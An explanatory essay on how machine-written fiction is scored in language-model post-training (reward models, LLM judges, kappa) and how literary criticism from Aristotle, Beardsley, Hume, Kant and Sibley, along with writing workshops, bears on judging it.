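# Judging machine-written fiction and poetry: what literary criticism, writing teaching and prize juries offer

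## How models learn to write, and how their writing is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People now use these models to write stories, poems and parts of novels. Prize juries and editors have to judge how good this writing is when it appears in submissions, as do teachers when it appears in coursework. The companies that build the models have to judge it earlier, because they train the models partly on judgments of texts. Critics, writing teachers and juries were arguing about how to judge writing long before language models existed, and they have never agreed.

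### From base model to assistant

Training starts with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The program predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue a text and do little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prompted one base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

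A base model doesn't reliably follow requests, so researchers who want fiction from one give it text that a story would naturally continue. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) supplied the first 40 to 90 per cent of a human story and collected what followed. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) supplied the label "Writing prompt", a one-line premise and then the label "Response". The program draws each token at random, favouring the probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. One prompt can therefore yield many different stories, and researchers also measure how much they differ.

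Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The companies behind the leading commercial models have not published full details of how they do it, so the best accounts come from open projects. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe one open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also released the data and the intermediate versions of the models. Commercial post-training probably differs a good deal in scale and detail.

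The usual starting point is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with responses worth imitating and train the model to predict those responses, token by token, as before. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT used around 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the responses to two other language models. SFT already involves judging writing, if only because someone decides which responses the model should imitate.

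Preference tuning adds comparisons, in which a person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. One way to use these picks is to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any text, to score the picked response above the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes several responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) addresses the same mathematical problem without a reward model, by training the assistant directly on the pairs to move it towards the picked response and away from the rejected one.

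Training on preferences between pairs of responses uses little of the rater's judgement. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters marked how strongly they preferred one response over the other on an eight-point scale, but training used only which one they preferred. The preferred response also doesn't have to be good, because the rater is only comparing it with the other one.

The rater is often a model. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one by a model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but biased. For a large share of Olmo 3's preference data, the developers labeled a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model because of the difference in size, without having a person or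 a model compare the two.

Fiction has reward models of its own. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, trained one on roughly 100,000 pairs of stories, and it is worth looking at what counted as a preference:

- In about 6,000 pairs, the better story was the one with more readers on Douban, a Chinese website.
- In about 30,000, it was a human story, set against a machine rewrite with a deliberate flaw such as a damaged ending.
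- In about 10,000, two models continued the same opening, and the better continuation was the one whose model had seen the human author's version.
- In the rest, a language model chose.

The team used 20 samples to check the assumption that the human originals were better than the rewrites. A reward model trained this way produces a single number that reflects popularity, human authorship and another model's judgments.

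The last stage is more reinforcement learning, now with an automatic checker wherever the task allows one. In Olmo 3's training, a mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and a program earned its reward by passing tests. Open-ended conversation has no correct answer to check against, so Ettinger and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3 32B, read each response and score it between 0 and 1. A request for a poem would fall into this group.

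### Why a story has no answer key

People can settle a disagreement about a sum by working it through, and they can check a program by running its tests. Lambert's counterexample is a pair of poems. In February 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in neat rhyming couplets and ends on love and grace. The other rhymes more loosely, and the fish's three-second memory makes each lap of the bowl feel new. Lambert asks which is better but doesn't answer. A reader could defend either choice, and no calculation would prove that reader wrong.

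Supplying a reference story wouldn't help much, because a story can differ from it at every point and be better, or follow it closely and be lifeless.

Some parts of a creative task have right answers. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) gave models 160 story briefs. One asks for a story about an android maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. The story must address her as "you", include the phrase "cold silicon dawn" and end with her opening a hidden room full of sleeping children. Anyone can check whether a story meets these requirements. But the researchers note that a story can contain the required protagonist, phrase, reveal and ending and still fail in its pacing or in how one event leads to the next. People mostly argue about qualities like these rather than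 the checkable requirements.

### Rubrics, comparisons and LLM judges

A rubric is a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. Singh and colleagues scored each explicit demand 0, 0.5 or 1 on a checklist, and separately rated every story from 1 to 5 on craft, structure and coherence, originality, genre effectiveness and characterisation. Developers also use rubric scores, assigned by a language model, as rewards in training. In an example from Lambert's book, the rubric for a request about museum exhibits has some items labelled as hard rules (exactly five artefacts) and others as principles (language that stimulates curiosity), which need judgement however carefully they are worded.

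A rubric lets anyone see where a score came from, but *UniCreative* (2026) points out that a score such as "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. One rater's 3 may well be another's 4. In the study of the android brief and its companions, three people rated the same 100 stories with the same rubric, and their absolute scores still varied substantially.

In a pairwise comparison, a rater reads two texts and picks the better one, so nobody has to decide what a score of 4 means. The pick doesn't show whether both texts were excellent or both were dreadful. It also doesn't show why one of them won, an objection that *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) raises against existing reward models for stories. Whether raters score texts or compare them, researchers usually hide who or what wrote each one, which is called blind reading.

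Both methods need a rater, and an LLM judge is a language model in that role. Nik Khah and Bahreini used about the simplest version possible. They gave a model two stories, labelled A and B, followed by "The more creative response is Response", and measured the probability it assigned to A and to B as the next token. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour one position regardless of which story is in it. Earlier work had also found that judges tend to favour longer texts and their own writing. Many current judges write out reasons before the verdict, which people can inspect, though the reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

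A judge's preferences matter more when its verdicts are used in training, because a model trained on them will produce more of whatever the judge already favours. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), judges built on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 preferred model-written sections of academic papers to expert human ones in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of comparisons, depending on the set-up. These comparisons did not include stories, but the same concern applies to judging them.

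### Measuring agreement

Fiction and poetry have no answer key, so the main check on a verdict is whether other raters reach it independently. The raw percentage of matching verdicts overstates agreement, because two raters will sometimes match by chance. Researchers usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa.

Suppose two raters each read 100 pairs, with one human story and one machine story in every pair, and pick the better.

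| | Rater B picks human | Rater B picks machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A picks human | 45 | 15 |
| Rater A picks machine | 15 | 25 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, or 0.70. Each picked the human story 60 times. Two people who never opened the stories and guessed at those rates would both say "human" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both say "machine" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance alone gives 0.52. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available:

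κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater had picked the human story 80 times and they still agreed on 70 pairs, chance agreement would rise to 0.68 and kappa would fall to about 0.06. So 70 per cent agreement can come from a moderately consistent panel or from one barely better than guessing. Raw agreement is most misleading where one kind of text nearly always wins.

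Kappa depends a lot on what raters have to decide. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68 between an emotion-labeling program and human annotators when sorting sentences from fiction into broad families of emotion. Deciding which of two stories is better is a less clearly defined task. A low kappa on that task is also hard to interpret, because careless raters and careful readers who want different things can produce the same score.

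Odds ratios and AI-text detectors come up often in this research. An odds ratio compares how strongly two groups lean towards the same choice, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. If experts pick the human story in 80 of 100 pairs, their odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If ordinary readers pick it in 50, their odds are 1, so the odds ratio is 4. This is easy to misread, because the experts are 1.6 times as likely to pick the human story, not four times. An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, typically from statistical patterns in the wording. It can mistake human writing for machine writing and the reverse, and its score doesn't measure how good the writing is.

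### Four views of literary judgement

What a rating of a story is a rating of depends on what literary judgement rests on, and there are four main views.

One view of literary judgement is that good writing has features critics can state in general terms, so a verdict is sound when it follows from those criteria. A second relies on trained readers, who notice things in a particular text that no list prepared in advance would have told them to look for. A third holds that a poem or story is something a person did, and that a reader who knows nothing about the maker misses part of what there is to judge. A fourth holds that value depends on communities of readers, each with its own habits and expectations, so a story may be good for one community and poor for another, with no higher standard to settle the disagreement.

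This is partly a dispute about what "good" means, which no experiment will settle, but the views also depend on facts. If general criteria are enough to judge a story, strangers using the same rubric should give similar scores, and those scores should match what careful readers think of the whole story. If good judgment comes from training, training should bring readers closer to agreement, unless it only teaches them one school's taste. Other factual questions are whether experts and ordinary readers want different things from a story, or the same things in different amounts, and whether juries that read blind can judge from the text alone. Since post-training feeds somebody's preferences back into the model, it also matters whose preferences they were and whether the resulting stories are more alike than the base model's.

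## The view that good writing meets general criteria

Aristotle's *Poetics*, from the fourth century BC, is the oldest surviving attempt to say at length what makes a literary work good. Most of it concerns tragedy. A plot, Aristotle wrote, needs a beginning, a middle and an end, and each event should follow from earlier ones by necessity or probability. If an episode can be moved or removed without disturbing the rest, it isn't part of the whole. Following one hero through life doesn't unify a poem, because many unconnected things happen to one person. The plot should also be short enough for an audience to remember. "Beauty is a matter of size and order", he wrote, in the translation that The Great Ideas (2022) quotes. Readers can still apply these standards to later plays.

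### Why a reason has to be general

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley (1915–1985) gave the view its most influential modern defence in his book *Aesthetics* (1958) and a short paper, *On the generality of critical reasons* (1962). He thought philosophers of art should study what critics say about works and whether those claims are justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley’s Aesthetics*, he sided with the New Criticism, a school that focused on the text and set aside the author's life and the individual reader's feelings.

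Beardsley held that a critic who argues for a poem wants people to agree that it is good, rather than to like it, according to Wilhelmi (1999) in a Swedish exchange about Beardsley's theory. A person can accept that a poem is good and still not enjoy it, so the critic needs reasons that would count for someone with different tastes.

Julia Peters describes the full argument behind a verdict such as "this story is good because its ending grows out of its opening". It has two premises, that the work has the quality and that works with the quality are better for having it. Without the second, general premise, the ending is no reason to call the story good. If the critic then marked down another story because its ending grows out of its opening, and couldn't name any relevant difference between the two, most people would conclude that the ending wasn't the reason for either verdict. Teachers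 rely on the same assumption when they explain why a paragraph drags and expect the student to use the explanation on the next draft.

Strahovnik (2004), in *The Riddle of Aesthetic Principles*, discusses a puzzle from the philosophers Oliver Conolly and Bashshar Haydar that shows what is at stake. Each of these statements looks true, but they can't all be:

- Critics give reasons for their verdicts.
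- Reasons depend on general principles.
- There are no general principles for judging art.

Beardsley rejected the last of these claims. The philosopher Arnold Isenberg in effect rejected the first. He thought that a critic who points to a feature is directing other people's attention so that they see what the critic saw, rather than supplying a premise. Particularists, who think a feature's contribution depends on the work it appears in, reject the claim that reasons need principles.

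Strahovnik, a particularist, has a good reply to the argument from consistency. A consistent critic has to judge two exactly similar works alike, but consistency doesn't require an ending of a certain kind to count the same way in works that differ in other respects. So the argument shows that a critic must give some explanation when the verdicts differ, but it doesn't establish a list of criteria. To establish one, Beardsley had to find features that always count the same way.

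### Unity, complexity and intensity

Beardsley proposed three general criteria: unity, complexity and intensity. Unity combines coherence, meaning that the parts belong together, and completeness, meaning that nothing seems to be missing. Complexity depends on how many different elements a work has and how they relate. Intensity is the strength of what he called regional qualities, which belong to a whole stretch of a work even if no single part has them. For example, a dinner scene can be menacing even if no single sentence in it is.

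As Jovanović (2015) states the rule in *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, more of any one of these, with no less of the other two, always makes a work better. A limerick can still be more unified than *Moby-Dick* without being the better work, because it is so much less complex. Teaching slides from Lund University set out one application as a syllogism: complexity is always good to some degree, a certain painting by Duchamp is complex, so the painting is good to some degree. For an overall verdict, the critic has to weigh all three together without a formula.

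Beardsley chose these three criteria partly for historical reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics* describes his long analysis of the reasons that critics had given. It also traces unity back to Aristotle and quotes Francis Hutcheson's eighteenth-century formula that "Uniformity in variety always makes an object beautiful", which combines unity with something like complexity. Beardsley added intensity. He excluded reasons about how a work came to exist or how it affected an audience, because he wanted reasons that anyone could check against the work.

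The other part of Beardsley's answer was his theory that a work is valuable for its capacity to cause aesthetic experience, and that these three features produce it. *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* accepts this account of value but argues that other features also cause such experience. If that is right, a judge could score a story accurately on all three and still miss part of what makes it good.

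### Finer criteria from Shklovsky and Genette

Criteria this broad don't give an editor much to say about a particular paragraph. Two twentieth-century traditions offer something more precise.

The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky argued in his 1917 essay "Art as Technique" (also translated as "Art as Device") that habit makes perception automatic, so people recognise familiar things without really looking at them. Art can make them look again, through an unexpected description or a form that takes effort to read. Shklovsky called this *ostranenie*, usually translated as defamiliarisation. One of his examples was Tolstoy's story "Kholstomer", narrated largely by a horse who can't understand why men say "mine" about land they have never walked on. A critic can ask of almost any sentence whether it makes the reader see the thing or merely recognise it.

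van Heerden and Bas (2021), in *AI as Author*, used this idea to criticise the standards that researchers then commonly applied to machine-written text, such as fluency, coherence and readability. OpenAI had listed fires burning under water among the failures of GPT-2, its 2019 model. In a news report that is an error, but van Heerden and Bas thought it a rather intriguing image for a poem. They also discuss a 2017 experiment in which half the evaluators took poems by Dickinson, Dryden, Tennyson and Shakespeare for machine work. Old-fashioned English may explain some of that, but the evaluators may also have mistaken difficulty for incompetence.

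Strangeness can't be the only criterion, though, because a base model at a high enough temperature will produce any amount of it. The oddness of Tolstoy's horse helps the reader understand something about property, and a critic has to show that an odd sentence gives some insight of this kind before calling it good.

Narratology, the study of how stories are told, provides terms for describing them. In *Narrative Discourse* (1972), the French critic Gérard Genette compared the events of a story with how they are told, using mainly Proust as his example. Order concerns the sequence in which events are told. A novel may open with a murder and reveal its causes two hundred pages later. Duration concerns how much text an event receives relative to the time it takes. A writer can give ten pages to a conversation and one line to a marriage, skip a decade, or stop the action to describe a room. Frequency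 concerns repetition. A writer can narrate one quarrel three times from different sides, or use a single sentence for something that happened every Sunday for years.

These terms let a critic say exactly where a problem lies, though they are not evaluative by themselves, since a flashback is neither good nor bad. Instead of "the middle drags", a critic can say "the journey gets a full scene and the betrayal gets a summary", which another reader can check. Test designers have borrowed some of these terms. The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a checklist for scoring stories, includes an item on the balance between scene and summary, and the StoryScope project compares human and machine fiction by narrative features of this general kind.

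### When a merit becomes a fault

For any merit on a list, somebody can usually think of a work that it would ruin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* recounts Isenberg's example of a critic who praises a painting for the wavelike contour formed by a group of figures, though nobody thinks such a contour improves every painting. Isenberg claimed that all of criticism contains no purely descriptive statement about which a person would say in advance, "If it is true, I shall like that work so much the better".

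Beardsley could accept this for contours, and for most of what critics mention. His three primary criteria were unity, complexity and intensity. Secondary criteria, such as humour, improve a work only alongside certain other features, and only by increasing one of those three. In *Macbeth* a drunken porter makes jokes at the castle gate just after the king's murder, and on one common reading the jokes make the murder more horrible. In another tragedy similar jokes might release the tension. Humour would then be a merit in one play and a flaw in the other, but intensity would be a merit in both, so the reversal doesn't refute Beardsley's theory.

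The claim that the primary criteria never count against a work is harder to defend. In *Slutreplik*, the closing reply in the Swedish exchange, Wilhelmi (1999) argues that Luis Buñuel's loosely organised films are good because they lack unity, and would be worse with more of it. Matisse aimed at simplicity, so greater complexity would have damaged his paintings. Beardsley had anticipated such complaints, writing that a critic who calls a work too unified will turn out to mean that it is too simple or too cold.

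That is often true. When readers call a story too tidy, they can usually name something it has lost by being tidy. But Beardsley can redescribe any counterexample in this way, so it is unclear what would count against him. A test would be to make a Buñuel film more unified without making it any less complex or intense, and see whether it gets worse, but nobody could change only the unity. This protects the rule from refutation but also makes it hard to use, because an editor can't change only one quality either.

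The British philosopher Frank Sibley offered a more flexible account in "General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics" (1983). He agreed with Beardsley that critical reasons are general, but he didn't think any feature improves every work that has it, because the qualities of a work affect one another. He asked which reasons make sense without further explanation. "Good because it is comical" does, but "good because it is yellow" and "good because it lasts twelve minutes" don't. Grace, balance and dramatic intensity are merits in this sense, while garishness and sentimentality are faults.

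Sibley held that a merit can still harm a particular work, but that the critic must then explain what made it a defect there. A critic who says "The play is worse for being funny" might explain that the jokes arrive just as the audience has begun to feel afraid. This explanation points to another merit that the jokes damaged. General criteria are therefore defaults, and critics must explain any departure from them. Sibley denied that any mechanical procedure could decide which qualities are real defects in a work. In his earlier paper "Aesthetic Concepts", he had likewise denied that a neutral description could prove a work graceful.

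Strahovnik mentions a case that tests this. At a presentation of Andrzej Stasiuk's novel *Nine*, a critic praised it for combining lyrical sentimentality with brutal description, two qualities that critics usually count as faults. Sibley could accept the praise, since the critic explained why these usual faults were merits here. Conolly and Haydar have a deeper worry, that even when humour helps a play in the normal way, it helps because of everything else in the play. A full explanation would then always have to describe the whole play, and it becomes unclear how normal cases differ from reversed ones. Bergqvist, in *Why Sibley is Not a Generalist After All* (2010), classes Sibley as a particularist. Jovanović objects that he explicitly rejected particularism. However, she doubts that his self-sufficient reasons are as complete as he thought, because a listener can always ask why a quality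 was an advantage in a particular work.

The defaults still seem worth keeping because they establish who has to explain what. A jury can use them even if philosophers can't agree on what to call them.

Other philosophers have tried weaker principles. Stephen Davies restricted them to types of work, so that a quality might improve Hollywood Westerns but not symphonies. John Bender proposed only that works with a certain quality tend to be better for it. Both proposals fit the way editors talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that critics would have to discover such principles by observing good works, and so must already be able to recognise good works without them. Principles discovered this way can't be more reliable than the critics' judgments of those works.

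Machine writing poses a further problem for relying on tendencies. Suppose that striking similes did tend to accompany good prose when people wrote all of it, perhaps because writers who took trouble over similes took trouble over other things too. A model can easily put a simile in every sentence, so the old tendency is little help in judging the result.

### Scoring an invented passage

The following passage is invented, as a specimen of stock lyrical prose:

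> Rain had been falling since morning, soft as an apology. Mara stood at the window of her grandmother's kitchen and held the blue cup in both hands, though the tea had long gone cold. The house was quiet in the way that only a house in mourning can be quiet. Somewhere upstairs a clock kept counting hours that no longer belonged to anyone. She thought of all the things they had never said, and how silence, too, can be a kind of language. Outside, the rain went on forgiving the garden. Mara set down the cup. It was not an ending, she thought. It was only a door left open.

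The passage earns perhaps 4 out of 5 for unity. One woman stands in one room for a few minutes, every detail suits her grief, and the rain that began as an apology returns as forgiveness. The passage does worse on Aristotle's test, because an editor could cut the clock, or move it ahead of the quiet house, without changing anything else. The open door at the end is also unconnected to any earlier door or departure. The passage has a consistent mood but little structure, and the judge has to decide how much each matters in something this short.

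Complexity is low, say 2, and most readers would probably agree. The rain, the tea, the clock and the silence all convey the same sadness, and we learn nothing about the grandmother except that she is dead. A generous reader might infer from "apology" and "forgiving" that perhaps Mara wronged her grandmother and the calm surface hides guilt, but only those two words support this reading. A judge who accepts it could raise the score to 3.

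Intensity is harder to score. The passage is sad throughout, but by Shklovsky's standard the sadness is weak, because nothing here makes a reader look closely. Comparing a house in mourning to a house in mourning adds no information, the cup could be green without changing the effect, and many readers will recognise the line about silence and language before they finish it. That suggests a score of 2. Someone who has read little prose like this may find it very moving, but Beardsley would not have accepted the reaction itself as a reason. He thought the qualities of a work were there to be found by anyone sufficiently sensitive, attentive and experienced. The score for intensity therefore depends on who counts as experienced, which the three criteria don't define.

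Genette's terms help with the repair. The passage lingers over the cold tea, then covers years of family history in "all the things they had never said". Suppose the writer replaces that whole sentence with "On Thursday she had let the phone ring, because the film was nearly over." The passage now has an event, which adds some shabby, ordinary guilt to Mara's grief and gives the apology and the forgiveness something to refer to. The revision is more complex, no less unified and probably more intense. By Beardsley's rule it is better, and few editors seem likely to object.

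This verdict is firmer than any of the scores out of five, because Beardsley defined his criteria by what happens when a work has more of one and no less of the others. The criteria help much less in choosing between the passage and, say, a rambling comic monologue with more complexity and less unity. A jury choosing between unrelated stories nearly always faces this kind of choice.

A magazine editor might receive sixty stories in one month, each with its own version of Mara at the window. The sixtieth would score as well as the first on the three criteria, because unity, complexity and intensity are features of a single work and don't depend on the other fifty-nine. The editor could treat all sixty as one work and mark it down for lack of variety, but nobody wrote them as one work, and the low mark wouldn't show which story to reject.

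Shklovsky's criterion comes closer, because how worn an image is depends on what readers have met before. To use it here, the editor has to let a story's score fall as other stories arrive, even if the story itself doesn't change. A rubric item for originality allows this only if the rater remembers the other submissions. A fixed reward model that scores one story at a time can't take other stories into account, so if Mara's kitchen earns a high score once, it will earn the same score every time a model writes it.

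## The view that judgement belongs to trained readers

The score for intensity in Mara's kitchen depended on who counts as an experienced reader. The Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to define such a reader in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He also saw a problem with lists of criteria. He observed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, because the words already express praise and blame, but that critics stop agreeing when they have to say which pages are elegant. Two raters can likewise accept "vivid imagery" as a rubric item and disagree about every image in a story.

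### Hume's true judges

Hume held that beauty is a feeling in the reader and not a property of the poem. This seems to make every reader right, but hardly anyone accepts that. Someone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, with Milton would seem ridiculous. So Hume looked for readers whose feelings deserve more weight than other people's.

Hume explained what such readers can do with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume called this ability to pick out small ingredients in a mixture "delicacy". The two men would have had it even if nobody had emptied the barrel, though they would have found it harder to convince anyone. He compared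 the general rules of criticism to the key, because a critic can use them to silence a doubter, but studying the rules doesn't give anyone delicacy.

A true judge also needs practice, because a beginner may feel that a poem is good without being able to say which parts make it so. Hume recommended reading any important work more than once. A first reading is hurried, and some florid, superficial writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. A judge also needs to compare many works, because people who know few admire trivial beauties, or even faults. Being free from prejudice means forgetting whether the author is a friend or an enemy and taking the position of the author's intended audience. Finally, a judge needs good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose.

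Hume called the joint verdict of such judges the standard of taste. He didn't expect them to agree about everything. A reader may, without being at fault, prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle, in which the best works are those that true judges approve and true judges are recognised by their approval of the best works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, most recent commentators follow Peter Kivy, who replied in 1967 that the five marks identify a true judge without appealing to the judge's verdicts. That breaks the circle but starts a regress, because someone must then judge whether a critic's delicacy is fine enough and whether the critic has made the right comparisons.

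This problem is more serious for some marks than for others. An editor could test delicacy by changing one word in each of ten paragraphs and asking a reader to find the words that don't belong. Practice can mostly be checked from records. But whether someone has read the right books or is free of prejudice is partly a question of taste, and rival schools will disagree about it.

Hume also treated lasting admiration as evidence of merit. Homer had pleased readers in Athens two thousand years earlier and still pleased them in Paris and London, which fashion could not explain. But Hume also thought that ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison was like calling a pond as large as the ocean, and *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has far more admirers than Addison's essays. Some scholars, including James Shelley, avoid such problems by reading Hume's true judges as ideal figures who never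 disagree, though this means that no real jury could include one.

### Kant on agreement without rules

Immanuel Kant read Hume's essay in translation and agreed that judgements of beauty rest on feeling. But he wrote in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790) that a person who calls a flower beautiful claims everyone's agreement. Someone who likes the flower's smell makes no such claim, since the same smell gives some people a headache.

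Yet no proof can compel that agreement. If a poet reads Kant a poem that he dislikes, and shows that it follows the rules of famous critics, Kant will refuse to listen. He would sooner believe that the rules are wrong, or don't apply here, than judge the poem by them. Similarly, even if a cook lists the ingredients of a dish and Kant likes each one, he still has to taste the dish to judge it. Other people's votes can't settle the matter either, though they may give him reason to doubt himself. Kant describes a young poet who goes on believing in his poem when his friends and the public don't, and who changes his mind of his own accord only later, after practice has sharpened his judgement.

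Kant claims that others *ought* to agree with a judgement of beauty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains, so a survey in which readers disagree doesn't refute him. He argues that pleasure in beauty comes from a "free play" between imagination and understanding, which everyone uses to recognise ordinary objects. The main objection is that if free play occurs in all perception, everything should seem beautiful, and if it needs something more, nobody can assume that other people have it. Most of Kant's defenders accept that it needs something more, but they disagree about how to rescue the argument. He was also thinking mainly of nature, and most judgements about art may not be "pure" in his sense. His description of the claim is more convincing than his defence of it, because jurors do argue as though the others ought to see what they see,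 and they don't accept a rule as a substitute for reading the story.

### Why no description guarantees grace

Frank Sibley, who later defended merits as defaults, gave a more exact argument about rules in *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley 1959). Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a novel has many characters or takes place in a manufacturing town. To see that a poem is tightly knit, or that an episode strikes a false note, a reader needs taste, by which Sibley meant an ability to notice things and not a set of likes. Aesthetic qualities still depend on plain facts. A vase is delicate because of its curve and colour, and it is always fair to ask which features are responsible. Sibley asked whether any list of plain facts could guarantee that the vase is delicate.

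He compared "delicate" with words that do have conditions for their use. "Square" has an exact definition, four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no such definition, but some facts, such as being good at chess, can only count in favour of calling a person intelligent, and with enough of them nobody could deny it. An offer and an acceptance are enough for something to be called a "contract", unless there was something like fraud.

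"Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. Someone may tell us that a vase is pale pink, thin and slightly curved, with nothing heavy or angular about it, and we can still wonder whether it is delicate or insipid, because paleness, slimness and lightness typically go with both. Similarly, regular metre gives one poem its strength and makes another monotonous. A more precise vocabulary wouldn't help, since a thing is graceful because of one particular curve in one particular place, and the same curve might spoil something else.

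Sibley allowed some exceptions, mostly negative. If all the colours in a painting are pale pastels, it can't be garish, and a full enough description of a diseased face might justify calling it ugly. This suggests that a checklist could be more useful for catching bad prose than for confirming that prose is good. Three similes in every sentence would be strong evidence that a text is overwritten, but it is hard to think of a count that would be equally strong evidence of grace.

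This is consistent with Sibley's later view that grace is normally a merit, because a reader who accepts that view still needs taste to tell whether a paragraph is graceful. A rubric that awards points for graceful prose therefore still leaves the rater with the difficult task of judging whether the prose is graceful.

Sibley also imagined a man without taste who hides the fact by working out rules from shrewd observation. He would often say the right thing, but a slight change in an object might ruin his calculations without warning. A reward model also works from other people's verdicts, and it may have the same weakness. This matters in practice even to someone who doesn't care whether software can perceive delicacy, because training on a reward model's scores will also reinforce texts that score well for the wrong reasons.

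The philosopher Ted Cohen objected in 1973 that the distinction between plain and aesthetic remarks doesn't hold, since people with no special sensitivity can often tell which of several drawn lines is graceful. His objection makes the boundary less clear, and Sibley himself described easy cases near it, but Cohen doesn't supply the missing rule.

### What a critic's reasons do

If no description proves that a passage is graceful, it is unclear what critics achieve by describing it. Arnold Isenberg had offered an answer in "Critical Communication" (1949). The critic in his example, who described a wavelike contour, was writing about El Greco's *The Burial of the Count of Orgaz*. Someone who reads the remark away from the painting learns almost nothing about the quality the critic admired. In front of the painting, the same words lead the viewer's eye up and down the outline of the figures.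 The viewer may then see the quality directly, and seeing it completes the meaning of the words. The critic has succeeded once both people see the same thing, whether or not they both like it.

Sibley thought Isenberg had confused two questions, whether a work has a certain quality and whether it is good. But Sibley's account of how critics work is similar to Isenberg's. He says critics point to a detail, name the quality they want people to notice, try a metaphor, compare the work with another, or ask how much weaker a painting would be if one yellow were lighter. If "swirling" fails, they try "writhing". Sometimes a sweep of the arm works better than any of these. Hume had also noticed that many people who perceive beauty only faintly can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out.

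A confident critic can also talk people into seeing things that aren't there, and this would pass Isenberg's test. One safeguard is to ask whether the listener can find further details that fit without the critic's help.

### The workshop

The creative writing workshop puts this view of judgement into practice. In the traditional form, about a dozen students read a classmate's story in advance and write comments on it. In class they discuss it for perhaps forty minutes while the author listens in silence. They usually start by describing the story and what works in it, then move on to what doesn't, and the teacher presses them to support their comments with passages from the story. The author may ask questions at the end and takes home the marked copies.

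If a class were discussing the passage about Mara, one student might say that she believed in the grief when Mara kept holding a cup of cold tea. Another might say that he had read about three cups of cold tea that term. The teacher could ask what would surprise them, and someone might suggest that Mara drinks it. The class would have noticed where a response began, looked for its cause and tried out a change, without applying a rule about such details.

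A workshop trains readers at least as much as it trains writers. In a class of twelve where everyone submits twice, each student discusses twenty-two stories by other people. The author stays silent during the discussion because a published story has to work without its author explaining it.

Researchers often recruit writers with MFAs as expert judges of machine fiction, so the tastes taught in MFA programmes may affect the results. The literary historian Mark McGurl, in *The Program Era* (2009), called the rise of the creative writing programme the most important event in postwar American literary history. The Iowa Writers' Workshop opened in 1936, and by 2004 the United States had more than 350 programmes. McGurl connected them with advice such as "show, don't tell" and "find your voice", and with the fiction of Flannery O'Connor and Raymond Carver, who both studied at Iowa. He thought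 the programmes had helped to produce more good fiction than anyone has time to read, and he didn't think they had ruined American writing. But if he is right, workshop taste comes from particular institutions at a particular time, and a graduate may mistake it for good judgement in general.

In *Craft in the Real World* (2021), Matthew Salesses defines craft as a set of expectations, and argues that workshops teach the expectations of one culture, mainly those of white American readers, as though they were simply good technique. The usual advice is that a story needs conflict and that the main character's choices should drive it. Salesses contrasts this with East Asian forms such as *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part structure that depends on an unexpected turn and doesn't need a conflict. Workshop members who know only the American convention may tell the writer of such a story that nothing happens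 in it.

Felicia Rose Chavez, in *The Anti-Racist Writing Workshop* (2021), objects especially to making authors stay silent while their work is discussed. A student of colour may have to listen while classmates misread what her own community would understand at once. Chavez has authors set the questions for discussion, and the class works out together what its craft terms mean.

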